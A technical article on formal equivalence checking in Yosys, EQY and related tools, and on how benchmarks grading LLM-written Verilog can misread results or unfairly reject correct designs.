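Word-level methods keep a number as a single variable for as long as possible instead of splitting it into bits. Liew explains that the major word-level solvers first rewrite products in a standard order. `x * y` and `y * x` then become the same expression, so the underlying SAT solver doesn't have to compare two multipliers. This works only if both designs still contain the multiplication operator. When rewriting is not enough, the solvers translate the problem into gates and clauses.

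Zhu and colleagues' EquivFusion lets users choose either form for the miter. In one test, they compared a dot product written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, with a gate-level netlist. The solver proved the designs equivalent with 8-bit outputs but found a difference when both had 32-bit outputs. Only the netlist extended the sign of its intermediate results, and this difference could not appear in the 8-bit outputs.

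### The basic check in Yosys

The following Yosys script compares two files that each define a module named `mux2`:

```
read_verilog reference.v
rename mux2 reference
read_verilog candidate.v
rename mux2 candidate
proc
miter -equiv -flatten -make_outputs reference candidate compare
sat -verify -prove trigger 0 -timeout 60 -show-inputs -show-outputs compare
```

| Command or option | What it does |
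|---|---|
| `read_verilog` | Loads a file |
| `rename` | Gives the two modules different names |
| `proc` | Converts `always` blocks into multiplexers and other circuit elements |
| `miter -equiv` | Builds the miter, whose output `trigger` is 1 when the designs differ |
| `-flatten` | Merges the contents of both modules into the miter |
| `-make_outputs` | Keeps the original outputs so that a counterexample can show them |
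| `sat -prove trigger 0` | Tries to prove that `trigger` is always 0 |
| `-verify` | Stops with an error if the proof fails |
| `-timeout 60` | Limits the solver to 60 seconds |
| `-show-inputs -show-outputs` | Prints the input and output values of any counterexample |

The `sat` command translates Verilog operators into clauses itself, so the script needs no separate synthesis to gates. With `-verify`, a timeout counts as an error just as a counterexample does, so a grader has to read the log to tell them apart or use `-verify-no-timeout`. The `-dump_cnf` option saves the clauses to a file for use with another solver.

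YosysHQ's *Symbolic model checking* has a similar script that compares a 32-bit adder with a version built from two 16-bit additions. The resulting problem has 945 variables and 2,505 clauses, and Yosys prints "no model found: SUCCESS!" A model here is a set of values that satisfies the clauses, so finding none means the adders are equivalent.

Yosys also has commands that compare internal signals. `equiv_make` pairs signals with the same name in both designs and marks each pair with a special cell. `equiv_simple` tries to prove each pair equal with a SAT solver, and `equiv_status -assert` reports an error if any remain unproven. *NotSoTiny* uses `equiv_simple` for the combinational part of its check.

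Matching by name works well when one design is a transformed copy of the other. It can mislead when the designs were written independently, because a model and an engineer may both name a wire `temp` and use it for different things. The pair then remains unproven, and `equiv_status -assert` reports an error even if all the outputs agree. An unproven pair comes without a counterexample, so it does not show that the candidate is wrong. The grader can avoid these mismatches by listing such names in a file for `equiv_make` to ignore, or by using the miter, which compares only the ports.

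Another command, `freduce`, merges equivalent signals even if their names differ, much as SAT sweeping does. For real verification work, YosysHQ recommends using its separate programs SBY and EQY instead of running these commands directly. EQY matches signals in the two designs, divides the comparison into smaller parts and applies a chosen proof method to each, as YosysHQ's *Equivalence Checking with Yosys (EQY) Documentation* describes.

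## Checking designs with registers

The outputs of a sequential design depend on what its registers hold, so a checker has to compare two designs over many clock cycles. Engineers usually avoid most of this work by pairing each register in one design with a register in the other.

### Pairing registers

Suppose the reference and the candidate each contain an eight-bit counter. The tool pairs the counters bit by bit and cuts both circuits at the registers. Each pair's current value becomes an extra input shared by both designs, and each register's next value becomes an extra output. This leaves two combinational circuits, which the tool can compare with an ordinary miter. If the paired registers start equal and the solver proves all outputs equal, the registers stay equal at every clock edge, so the designs always agree.

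*Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* (Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, 2006), which discusses IBM's processor designs, describes this method as by far the most widely used kind of formal verification in the industry. *An Efficient Flip-Flops Matching Engine* (Rahim, Rampon and colleagues, 2004) explains that commercial tools often rely on it because general sequential methods involve exploring the designs' states, which takes too much computation.

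The paired registers don't have to be identical. Feng and Abraham show how an engineer can tell a tool that one register holds the inverse of another, or that one register corresponds to two copies. But pairing fails if the two designs encode their states differently, as in this example:

```verilog
module reference (input clk, input reset, output y);
  reg [1:0] count;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) count <= 0;
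    else       count <= count + 1;
  assign y = (count == 3);
endmodule

module candidate (input clk, input reset, output y);
  reg [3:0] ring;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) ring <= 4'b0001;
    else       ring <= {ring[2:0], ring[3]};
  assign y = ring[3];
endmodule
```

The reference repeatedly counts from 0 to 3 and outputs 1 when the count is 3. The candidate moves a single 1 around a ring of four registers and outputs the value of the top register.

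| Clock edges since reset | `count` | `ring` | Reference output | Candidate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0001 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs always agree, but no register in the ring matches a register in the counter, even when inverted. For example, the top ring register is 1 only when both counter bits are 1. A tool that requires matching pairs of registers therefore could not prove the designs equal.

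A language model can easily produce such a pair, since both encodings are common in hardware. YosysHQ's `equiv_make` has an option, `-encfile`, that reads a file describing how one state encoding maps to another. This helps when a tool has changed the encoding and recorded the change, but a language model's answer comes without such a file.

### Both designs as one machine

Without pairs, the checker has to treat the two designs as one larger circuit, called the product machine. Its state is the contents of all the registers in both designs, and both designs receive the same inputs. Van Eijk gives it a single output, which is 1 when all corresponding outputs match. The designs are equivalent if this output is 1 for every input in every reachable state, meaning every state the machine can reach from its starting state.

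The counter has two bits and the ring has four, so their product machine has 2⁶, or 64, states. After a reset, the machine can reach only the four in the table. The outputs differ in 32 of the 60 unreachable states, including the one with `count` at 3 and `ring` at 0000.

A checker could list the reachable states of a machine this small and test each one. Larger designs have too many states to list, so the methods below work with sets of states instead of individual ones.

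### Checking the first N steps

A bounded check looks for a difference within the first N steps. The tool copies the product machine's logic N times, with separate inputs for each copy, and feeds each copy's next state into the following copy. This is called unrolling, and it turns the sequential problem into a combinational one that a SAT solver can take.

Let I(s) mean that s is a starting state, T(s, s′) that the machine can go from s to s′ in one clock cycle, and D(s) that the outputs differ in s. The solver looks for states that satisfy

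$$I(s_1) \land T(s_1,s_2) \land \dots \land T(s_{N-1},s_N) \land \big(D(s_1) \lor \dots \lor D(s_N)\big)$$

Any solution is a real counterexample, because it begins in a starting state. Suppose another candidate rotates the ring the wrong way. One clock edge after the reset, it has gone from 0001 to 1000 and outputs 1, while the reference outputs 0. A bounded check of two steps finds this mismatch.

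*Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) points out that trying each length in turn gives the shortest counterexample. The formula grows with every step, but many signals in the copies are equivalent. *FRAIG-BMC* (2025) describes a method that removes this redundancy and reports large speedups on several tasks, including sequential equivalence checking.

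If the solver finds no difference in a bounded check of N clock cycles, the designs agree for those cycles but may differ later. For example, if a timer should raise an alarm after 200 cycles and the candidate never raises it, a check of 100 cycles will miss the error.

A bounded check becomes a full proof if N steps are enough to visit every reachable state. Four steps are enough for the counter and the ring. But the number of steps a design needs is generally unknown, and a design with a 32-bit counter can need billions.

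### Proof by k-induction

To cover all later steps, k-induction combines a bounded check with a second proof:

- Base case: the outputs agree for the first k steps from the start.
- Induction step: whenever the outputs have agreed for k steps in a row, they also agree at the next one.

Sörensson (2010), in *Temporal Induction and SAT-Solving*, illustrates the method with k = 3. The base case shows that the property holds at steps 1 to 3. The induction step then shows that it holds at step 4. Since it now holds at steps 2 to 4, it must also hold at step 5, and so on for every later step.

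For the induction step, the solver looks for a sequence that breaks the rule. With A(s) meaning that the outputs agree in s, it tries to satisfy

$$A(s_1) \land T(s_1,s_2) \land \dots \land A(s_k) \land T(s_k,s_{k+1}) \land D(s_{k+1})$$

The formula leaves out I, so the sequence can begin in any state, reachable or not. This is why a correct design can fail the induction step. For the counter and the ring, three agreeing steps are not enough:

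| Step | `count` | `ring` | Reference output | Candidate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |

An empty ring cannot occur after a reset, but the solver has no way of knowing this from three agreeing outputs. Leaving the reset inactive, every additional agreeing step halves the number of possible starting points:

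| Agreeing steps assumed (k) | States from which the outputs agree that long | States from which the next step differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

With k = 4 the proof succeeds. Each of the four ring registers reaches the output once in four steps, so four steps with matching outputs determine the whole contents of the ring. This leaves only the four reachable states. Raising the reset during the sequence does not change the result, because it puts both designs into a reachable state.

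More generally, k has to be large enough for a wrong value hidden in a register to show up at an output. A chain of five registers that delays a signal needs k = 5. Sheeran and colleagues suggest starting with k equal to the length of the longest chain of registers, which is usually the smallest value that works. Most of the designs they had tried needed a fairly small k.

### An input that stops the clockwork

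Now suppose both designs have an enable input, `en`, and change state only when it is 1:

```verilog
else if (en) count <= count + 1;                // reference
else if (en) ring  <= {ring[2:0], ring[3]};     // candidate
```

The two designs are still equivalent, but plain k-induction fails for every k. The solver can start with `count` at 2 and `ring` at 0000, where both outputs are 0, and hold `en` at 0 for as many agreeing steps as the proof assumes. When it then sets `en` to 1, the counter moves to 3 and the outputs differ.

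This sequence is a counterexample to the induction step, not to equivalence. A grader that counts it as a mismatch would reject a correct candidate.

YosysHQ's *Temporal induction counterexample loop detection* adds an option to `smtbmc`, a proof program included with Yosys, to check for repeated states in the sequence from a failed induction step. If a state repeats, increasing k will not help.

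Another remedy is to forbid repeated states. Sheeran and colleagues show that k-induction becomes complete if all the states in the sequence must be distinct, so for equivalent designs some k always works. In the example, this rules out cycles with `en` at 0, because each one repeats a state. From any state where the designs' outputs can eventually differ, they now do so within four steps, so k = 4 works again.

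However, the extra condition adds a lot of work for the solver, which has to compare every pair of states in the sequence. For 30 steps, that means 465 comparisons of all the registers. The required k can also become very large. Suppose both designs also output the value of a 32-bit counter that runs even when `en` is 0. The ring can then stay unchanged while the machine passes through more than four billion different states, so the condition doesn't help in practice.

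### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that is true in every reachable state. The right one makes long sequences unnecessary. For the counter and the ring, it is that the ring holds 1 shifted left by the value of the counter:

```verilog
ring == (4'b0001 << count)
```

The solver can prove equivalence from this in one step:

1. The statement holds after a reset, when `count` is 0 and `ring` is 0001.
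2. If it holds now, it holds after the next clock edge. With `en` at 0, nothing changes. With `en` at 1, the 1 in the ring moves up one place and the counter goes up by one, or both return to the start together.
3. If it holds, the outputs agree, because the top ring register is 1 exactly when `count` is 3.

The empty ring violates the statement, so the check no longer has to consider it. Pairing registers is a special case of the same method, where the invariant is that every register equals its partner.

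An engineer comparing two versions of one design can often write the invariant by hand. A grader needs a new invariant for every candidate, because each may use different registers, and it has to find these invariants automatically.

Van Eijk's method looks for invariants in the form of matching signals. It first groups the signals that have equal values in the starting state and assumes that signals in the same group always match. It then checks whether the matches still hold after one clock cycle, splits the groups where they don't, and repeats until nothing changes. If the remaining matches imply that the outputs agree, the designs are equivalent. Baumgartner and colleagues use a similar loop, with random simulation and bounded checks to find the first candidate matches.

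How well this works can depend on how the reference is written. If the counter's code compares `count` with each of its four values, the four comparisons match the four ring registers, and together these matches form the invariant above. The code shown earlier compares `count` only with 3, so three of the ring registers have no matching signal. Van Eijk's method can add logic to the circuits to create more signals to match, but it still misses some equivalent pairs.

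Baumgartner and colleagues report that IBM's tool could handle designs with tens of thousands of registers. This depended partly on finding many matching signals inside the designs, and an independently written candidate may not have them.

### Property-directed reachability

Property-directed reachability (PDR), also called IC3, builds an invariant out of small facts about the registers. It looks for states that could lead to a difference and tries to show that the machine cannot reach them. In the example with an enable input, it could proceed like this:

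1. The solver finds a state one step away from a difference, with `count` at 2 and `ring` at 0000.
2. PDR looks for the part of this state that causes the problem. Any state with `count` at 2 and `ring[2]` at 0 leads to the same difference, so PDR tries to rule them all out at once.
3. The machine can enter such a state from one with `count` at 1 and `ring[1]` at 0, and it can enter that one from a state with `count` at 0 and `ring[0]` at 0.
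4. After a reset, `count` is 0 and `ring[0]` is 1. The machine could otherwise get to `count` at 0 and `ring[0]` at 0 only from a state with `count` at 3 and `ring[3]` at 0, where the outputs already differ.

This gives PDR three facts: `ring[0]` is 1 when `count` is 0, `ring[1]` is 1 when `count` is 1, and `ring[2]` is 1 when `count` is 2. Similar searches give nine more facts about which ring registers must be 0. Together with the requirement that the outputs agree, these twelve facts amount to the shift formula. An actual program may find them in a different order or combine some.

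If the backward search reaches a starting state instead, PDR has found a real counterexample. Each solver query covers only one clock cycle, so the formulas stay small, although there may be thousands of them.

PDR is complete for finite circuits, but it can take too long when the invariant has no short description in terms of individual bits. For example, the reference might store a 32-bit total while the candidate stores two partial sums and adds them at the output. The invariant is that the total equals the sum of the partial sums, but it becomes extremely long when written as facts about single bits because of the carries.

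### What the Yosys commands prove

Several Yosys commands check sequential designs, and their names and messages can suggest a stronger result than they give. In the following table, N is a number that the user chooses:

| Command | Checks the first steps | Covers all later steps |
|---|---|---|
| `sat -seq N` | Yes, N steps | No |
| `sat -tempinduct-baseonly -maxsteps N` | Yes, N steps | No |
| `sat -tempinduct-inductonly` | No | Yes, once the outputs have agreed long enough |
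| `sat -tempinduct` | Yes | Yes |
| `equiv_induct -seq N` | No | Yes, once the compared signals have agreed for N steps |

"Temporal induction" is another name for k-induction. The following script applies it to the counter and the ring:

```
read_verilog reference.v candidate.v
proc
miter -equiv -flatten -make_outputs reference candidate compare
sat -tempinduct -seq 1 -set-at 1 in_reset 1 -maxsteps 10 -timeout 60 -prove trigger 0 compare
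```

The `miter` command prefixes input names with `in_`, so `-set-at 1 in_reset 1` activates the reset in the first step. According to the help page for Yosys' `sat` command, `-maxsteps` limits the length of the induction, and the time limit applies to each solver call separately.

The option `-seq N` has a different meaning when used with `-tempinduct`. Yosys then ignores assertions in the first N steps, according to YosysHQ's change note *tests*. This is useful here because the outputs don't have to agree before the reset has taken effect. If no reset happens in those steps, the option can hide a real difference, so YosysHQ removed it from tests that didn't need it.

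With `-tempinduct`, Yosys also requires the states in the induction sequence to differ, except that the first two may be the same. The script therefore needs four agreeing steps for the original pair and five for the pair with an enable input.

The final messages need careful reading:

| Message from `sat` | Result |
|---|---|
| "Induction step proven: SUCCESS!" | Equivalent for any number of steps |
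| "proved base case for N steps: SUCCESS!" | No difference in the first N steps |
| "model found for base case: FAIL!" | Real counterexample |
| "Reached maximum number of time steps -> proof failed." | Undecided |
| "Interrupted SAT solver: TIMEOUT!" | Undecided |

Two of these messages contain the word "SUCCESS", but only one means the proof is complete. With `-verify`, Yosys returns the same error whether it finds a counterexample or the induction reaches its maximum length, so here too a grader has to read the log.

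The command `equiv_induct` omits the base case. In the source code by Wolf (2012), a check labeled "base case" tests only whether the compared signals can agree for a given number of steps from some state, not whether they do so from the designs' starting state. YosysHQ's *Use sat -tempinduct and comments for why equiv_opt not sufficient* describes the same gap and switches one of Yosys's tests to `sat -tempinduct` because of it.

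Suppose the counter and the ring have no reset port and get their starting values from `initial` blocks, and the candidate's ring wrongly starts at 0010. The outputs differ at the third step, but `equiv_induct` still accepts the pair. It does so because four agreeing steps would guarantee agreement from then on, and it never checks that those four steps occur.

A reset port closes much of this gap. The induction step covers every input, including a reset that becomes active after N agreeing steps, so the outputs must also agree during and after the reset. This argument works if the reset brings both designs into their proper starting states and the outputs don't depend directly on the reset signal. With a reset port, `equiv_induct` would reject the ring that starts at 0010.

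*NotSoTiny* describes its use of `equiv_induct` as a check from reset, valid for up to 30 cycles. Wolf's code doesn't check from reset, and the result of a successful induction step is not limited to a number of cycles. The 30 is the maximum number of agreeing steps the tool may assume before it gives up.

Unlike `sat -tempinduct`, `equiv_induct` does not require the states to differ, so it cannot prove the version with an enable input at any setting. If it cannot prove all signals together, it tries them one at a time. Each of these proofs still assumes that all the other compared signals agreed in the earlier steps, including signals that the tool never proves. The share of proved signals therefore does not reliably measure how much of a candidate is correct.

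### Dividing the work with EQY

EQY splits a comparison into partitions and can try several proof methods in turn on each one. YosysHQ's *Getting Started* demonstrates EQY on NERV, a very simple processor. The original code has a separate shifter for each of six instructions, and the new version has one shifter that all six share. A deliberate fault makes the new shifter read six bits of the shift distance instead of five.

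EQY proved 43 of the 44 partitions equivalent in an 18-second run. For the remaining one, it produced a counterexample in which the processor shifts a number by 34 places instead of 2, giving zero. After the correction, it proved the whole design equivalent in 21 seconds.

YosysHQ's *EQY Strategies* describes the available methods. The strategy `sat` runs `sat -tempinduct`, by default to a depth of five, and skips partitions that contain memories. The strategy `sby` passes the problem to other programs, including the PDR program in ABC. A grader can try quick induction first and PDR on whatever remains:

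```
[strategy quick]
use sat
depth 10

[strategy thorough]
use sby
engine abc pdr
timeout 300
```

The processor example suits EQY because the two versions share most of their code and signal names. The counter and the ring share only their ports, so EQY can do little to divide the check into smaller ones.

EQY's overall result, like the messages from `sat`, can be misread. According to YosysHQ's *EQY Output Directory Format*, EQY writes a file named `PASS` if it proves the whole design equivalent and one named `FAIL` otherwise, even if it only ran out of methods to try. It also reports a separate result for each partition, which can be `PASS`, `UNKNOWN`, `FAIL` or `ERROR`. A partition can fail even if the design has no fault, because EQY checks each partition in isolation, with inputs that may never occur in the complete circuit.

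### Verdicts and how to count them

A grader for sequential designs needs at least five verdicts:

| Verdict | What it means | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equal | The outputs agree for every allowed input sequence of any length | Correct |
| Equal up to N steps | No difference occurs in the first N steps | Separately, together with N |
| Counterexample | The outputs differ after a legal start with allowed inputs | Incorrect |
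| Undecided | The tool ran out of time, memory or induction steps | Separately |
| Could not be loaded | The tool could not read or convert one of the designs | Depends on the cause |

For each output, IBM's checker reports almost the same results: a proof, a mismatch, or an unsolved check with the number of steps known to be safe. Baumgartner and colleagues write that unsolved checks are uncommon and that engineers can almost always resolve them by adjusting the tool. Such adjustments are less practical for a benchmark with thousands of answers.

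A passing result is meaningful only if the tool checked the assertions. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026) describes a system that put its assertions in a separate module and attached it to the design with the Verilog command `bind`. The version of Yosys it used discarded that module with only a general notice, so every design passed. When the same assertions were written directly into the design, the tool found a fault it had missed.

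A grader that misreads a bounded result can make the opposite error and reject a correct design. Tran's system also checks that certain situations can occur, to avoid proofs about situations that never arise. For an 8-bit counter, one of these situations was reaching the highest value, 255, which takes at least 256 cycles. The search stopped earlier, so the system treated 255 as unreachable and rejected the counter in all five runs, although the language model had repaired it correctly and k-induction had proved every assertion.

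A grader can confirm a counterexample by replaying its inputs in a simulator, starting with the reset. If the simulated outputs match, the counterexample may come from the starting state or the treatment of X values rather than from a fault in the candidate.

If a candidate fails to load because it has a syntax error or lacks a required port, the failure counts against the model. If the reference doesn't load, the task is faulty and should not count for any model. A candidate may also fail to load because it uses a legal Verilog feature that the checker does not support. Its behavior is then still unknown, so the result should be recorded as undecided.

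The simplest way to report uncertain results is to give a range. Suppose a model writes 100 designs with these results:

| Verdict | Designs |
|---|---|
| Proved equal | 40 |
| Equal up to 30 steps | 15 |
| Counterexample | 30 |
| Undecided | 5 |
| Candidate could not be loaded because of its own errors | 10 |

The model solved between 40% and 60% of the tasks, depending on how many of the 20 unresolved designs are correct. Publishing only one of these bounds hides the 20-point gap.

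Pass@k also becomes a range when the checker leaves answers unresolved. If it proves 5 of 20 answers to a problem correct and leaves 3 unresolved, pass@1 lies between 25% and 40%, and pass@5 lies between about 81% and 95%.

The range also matters when comparing models. If one model has 50 proved designs and 2 unresolved, and another has 47 proved and 10 unresolved, the results don't show which model is better. The unresolved designs are unlikely to be a random sample, so a model that often writes unusual state encodings or long counters can lose points even if its designs are correct.

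## When a correct design differs from the reference

A counterexample proves that two designs differ, but it does not show which one is wrong. Someone has to take the inputs from the counterexample and work out what the specification requires for them:

- If it requires the reference's output, the candidate has a bug.
- If it requires the candidate's output, the reference is faulty or does not match the specification, and rejecting the candidate is unfair.
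- If it allows both outputs, the task is ambiguous, and the verdict depends on a choice that the model could not have known about.

### What a manual review of mismatches found

A mismatch in VeriThoughts can come from the first model, which wrote a question about existing code, or from the second, which answered it. To find out which was more common, Yubeaton and colleagues randomly sampled 50 matches and 50 mismatches. A human expert checked whether each question described the original code accurately and whether the generated code did what the question asked.

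| Result of the equivalence check | Only the question wrong | Only the code wrong | Both wrong | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 mismatches | 33 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

In two thirds of the 50 sampled mismatches, the second model had followed its instructions. The share among all mismatches is probably between about 52% and 78%. None of the 50 matches contained an error, but the true error rate among matches could still be as high as about 6%.

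It makes sense that matches are more reliable than mismatches. If a question is wrong, the generated code can match the original only if it departs from the question in just the right way.

The 66% figure should not be applied to benchmarks with carefully written specifications. A language model wrote these questions, with instructions to leave the reader something to think about, and some omit details that the original code depends on. One describes a shift register with two stages whose lengths are parameters, but gives no values for them. The original uses 256 bits for each stage and adds a register at the output, so an input bit comes out after 513 clock edges. The second model set both lengths to 1, so in its design the bit comes out after two. The reviewer counted this as an error in both the question and the code.

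The same example shows that the script can report a match for designs that differ. The VeriThoughts script starts all registers at zero and checks 50 solver steps, which cover about 25 rising clock edges. A candidate with the right lengths but no output register would be one cycle early, at edge 512, but the script would still report a match because it stops checking long before then.

The reviewer's labels are also open to dispute. In an example that Yubeaton and colleagues present as a code error, the question asks for the logical XOR of two four-bit numbers, which should be 1 when exactly one of them is nonzero. The two designs compute it differently:

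```verilog
!(a & b) && (a | b)            // reference
(|a || |b) && !(|a && |b)      // candidate
```

Here `|a` is 1 if any bit of `a` is 1. For `a` = 1 and `b` = 2, both numbers are nonzero, so the result should be 0. The candidate gives 0, but the reference gives 1 because it tests only whether the two numbers have a 1 in the same position. The formulas disagree on 50 of the 256 possible pairs, and the candidate is right on all 50 by the usual meaning of logical XOR. The rejection was therefore unfair, and the true number of pure code errors in the sample may be below eight.

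### A reset that the question changed

In the `dffrle_s` mismatch described earlier, the two designs have the same logic apart from the line that determines when the block runs:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)                     // reference
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_l)    // candidate
  if (!rst_l)  q <= 0;
  else if (se) q <= si;
  else if (en) q <= din;
```

The reset `rst_l` is active when it is 0. When `se` is 1, the register loads the test input `si`. Otherwise it loads `din` if `en` is 1 and keeps its value if `en` is 0. The table shows a reset that becomes active between two clock edges:

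| Moment | `rst_l` | Reference `q` | Candidate `q` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising clock edge, loading a 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between clock edges, reset becomes active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next rising clock edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solver correctly reported a difference, but the model's code should not have been rejected. The question specifies an asynchronous reset in both the port list and the description of the behavior. A candidate with a synchronous reset would have passed despite violating the specification.

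Another question in the dataset, for a three-bit counter, contradicts itself. Its description specifies a synchronous reset, but its port list labels the reset asynchronous. The original design has a synchronous reset, while the second model's design has an asynchronous one. Since no design can satisfy both statements, a benchmark should correct or drop such a question.

### A specification that leaves out the sign

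Guo and Zhao's benchmark ResBench includes a module for ReLU, a function common in neural networks that returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The specification is a single sentence: "Implement a Verilog module to compute the ReLU activation function." It does not mention whether the numbers are signed. Khosh Solat and colleagues compared answers that passed and failed the benchmark's testbench:

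```verilog
assign out = (in_0 > 0)     ? in_0 : 0;        // passes
assign out = (in_0 > 16'd0) ? in_0 : 16'd0;    // fails
```

Verilog treats a comparison as signed only if both sides are signed. A plain `0` is signed, but `16'd0` is not. The failing version compares its input with `16'd0`, so −5 is treated as 65,531, which is greater than zero, and passes through to the output. The same happens for all 32,768 negative inputs, so the module copies every input to its output.

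This rejection was mostly fair. ReLU leaves unsigned numbers unchanged, so a designer who knows the function can infer that the input must be signed. The specification should still have included this, because the model also has to choose how to represent negative numbers.

Khosh Solat and colleagues found that 22 of the 23 failing answers that compiled, from nine models, compute this same wrong function. They attribute the error to the missing detail in the specification. However, models trained on similar code may also tend to give every constant a width, which would produce the same error even with a better specification. The team planned to test its explanation by adding the missing sentence and generating new answers, using a rewording without that sentence as a control. As of August 2026, it had not reported a result.

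### A repair that may have been better than the reference

One part of *RTL-BenchLS* gives a model a bug report from a real hardware project and compares the model's repair with the maintainers' patch. Issue 1178 of Ibex, a processor core maintained by lowRISC, concerns the unit that decides which regions of memory a program may use.

The low bits of each region's address encode the region's size. To decide whether to ignore a given address bit, the unit checks whether all the bits below it are 1, down to a starting position. The maintainers' patch moved that starting position from `PMPGranularity+2` to `PMPGranularity+1`.

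Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same change and passed. Llama 3.3 rewrote the calculation in an equivalent form and also passed. GPT-4o changed every `+2` in the file to `+1`, which altered the widths of unrelated signals, so its rejection was fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right place but added a separate branch for `PMPGranularity == 0`, and its repair failed.

*RTL-BenchLS* describes the extra branch as over-engineering that produced a structurally different design. Llama 3.3's passing repair shows that a structural difference alone cannot explain a counterexample, so the branch must have changed an output, unless the tool failed to reach a verdict.

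The branch was probably needed. According to the Ibex documentation page *Physical Memory Protection (PMP)*, `PMPGranularity` sets the smallest region size and is 0 by default. With that setting, the patch moves the starting position from bit 2 to bit 1. RISC-V, the standard that Ibex follows, stores region addresses in units of four bytes, so bit 1 of the full address should always be 0. The check for all ones would then never succeed, and a region that should cover 16 bytes would cover only 8.

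A later version of the source code, lowRISC's *ibex pmp.sv*, has a branch for exactly this case. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```verilog
if (PMPGranularity == 0)
  mask[b] = (mode != NAPOT) | ~&addr[b-1:2];
else
  mask[b] = (mode != NAPOT) | ~&addr[b-1:PMPGranularity+1];
```

If Haiku's branch also started at bit 2, its repair was correct at the default setting and the reference was not, so the rejection was unfair. Replaying the counterexample with realistic addresses would settle the question. The case also shows that a patch can be a flawed reference. A maintainer can fix the reported bug and introduce another, and a model that avoids the new bug then fails the check.

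### Designs that answer later

Timing is another common reason for a correct design to fail. Suppose the reference multiplies two numbers and stores the product in a register, while the candidate has a second register:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) p <= a * b;    // reference

always @(posedge clk) begin          // candidate
  m <= a * b;
  p <= m;
end
```

This arrangement is called a pipeline. It allows a faster clock and still accepts new numbers in every cycle, but each product comes out one cycle later:

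| Clock edge | `a` | `b` | Reference `p` | Candidate `p` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Not yet valid |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

A cycle-by-cycle check rejects the candidate. The rejection is fair if the specification requires the product at the next clock edge, because the surrounding circuit would otherwise read the previous product. If the specification requires only a multiplier with a registered output, the candidate and the reference both meet it.

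### Remedies and their costs

A grader can accept more correct designs in several ways, each with a cost:

| Remedy | Differences it accepts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Input constraints | Those on inputs that the specification rules out | Faults that only these inputs would expose |
| Delay alignment | A fixed number of extra cycles | Detection of a wrong delay |
| Comparing completed transactions | Any delay up to a limit | Checks on outputs before the result is ready |
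| Several references | A fixed list of alternative behaviors | Simplicity, since every reference needs its own checks |
| A repaired specification | None, because it removes the ambiguity | Comparability with earlier scores |

Delay alignment for the multiplier requires only one extra register at the reference's output. The method fails if the delay varies, as in a divider that finishes early when the numbers are small.

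A transaction is one complete operation, from the inputs that start it to the final result. To compare transactions, the grader starts the same operation in both designs, waits for each to signal that it has finished, and compares the results. It also has to prove that the candidate finishes within a set number of cycles.

Checking one transaction from reset can miss faults in the next one. For example, a divider might fail to clear an internal register, so only its first result is correct. The grader can catch this by checking two operations in a row or, better, by starting from every idle state the design can reach. If the specification allows a new operation to begin before the last one has ended, the check must include overlapping operations too.

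Using several references works best when the specification leaves only a few clear choices open. If the specification does not mention the reset style, the grader can accept a design that matches either a synchronous-reset or an asynchronous-reset reference. But the number of references doubles with each independent yes-or-no choice, so three choices require eight.

Repairing the specification deals with the cause, but it is hard to automate. *VClare* (2026) divides specification defects into vagueness, contradiction and incompleteness, and tests two kinds of repair. In the first, a language model looks for inconsistencies in the text. This helped with contradictions in single-module tasks but made results worse on complex multi-module designs, which had too much detail for the model to handle. The second simulates several candidate designs and groups them by behavior. It remained effective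 at all levels of complexity, but because it relies on simulation, it can put two different designs in the same group if the tests miss the difference.

A person who repairs a specification by looking at the reference can reveal too much of the solution. The repaired text should state the required behavior, such as "the input is a signed 16-bit number", without describing how the reference implements it.

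### References written in C

In industry, the reference for an arithmetic circuit is often a program in C or C++. Engineers can run such a program quickly and test it before any hardware exists. A C function also has no clock, so it defines what the result should be without fixing when it appears. A reference for the multiplier above takes one line:

```c
uint16_t product(uint8_t a, uint8_t b) { return a * b; }
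```

A C-to-RTL checker compares such a function with a hardware design in five steps:

1. It turns the C function into a formula, copying the body of each loop as many times as the loop runs.
2. It unrolls the hardware design for the number of clock cycles that one operation takes. For the pipelined multiplier, this is two.
3. It connects the function's arguments and result to the design's ports, following a list from the engineer.
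4. It applies the engineer's constraints on the inputs.
5. It joins both formulas in a miter and gives them to a solver.

Raia, Rigano and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Formal Equivalence Verification*, applied this method to three signal-processing circuits from the chip company STMicroelectronics, using Cadence's tool Jasper C2RTL. One circuit multiplies and adds, and can reuse its previous results as inputs. The C function keeps nothing between calls, so the team gave it extra inputs for the previous results and added the assumption that these inputs equal the outputs of the previous operation.

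At first, the tool could not prove or disprove two of the unit's 13 operations after about 12 hours, even with the numbers reduced from 32 bits to 8. After the team rewrote the properties, the tool verified all the operations at 32 bits in 99 seconds. The proof covers the control logic but not the floating-point arithmetic, which the team replaced with simpler models because it came from another company.

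A tone generator was also too hard to verify in one piece. The tool had no result after 48 hours for the mode that produces two tones. The team then had the tool prove that the C program and the circuit agree at two intermediate points, and use those results in the final proof. This took 33 minutes.

The third circuit adjusts the strength of a received signal. The tool proved three of the circuit's five modes and left two undecided after about 48 hours. It also found two mismatches caused by numerical overflow, which months of simulation had missed.

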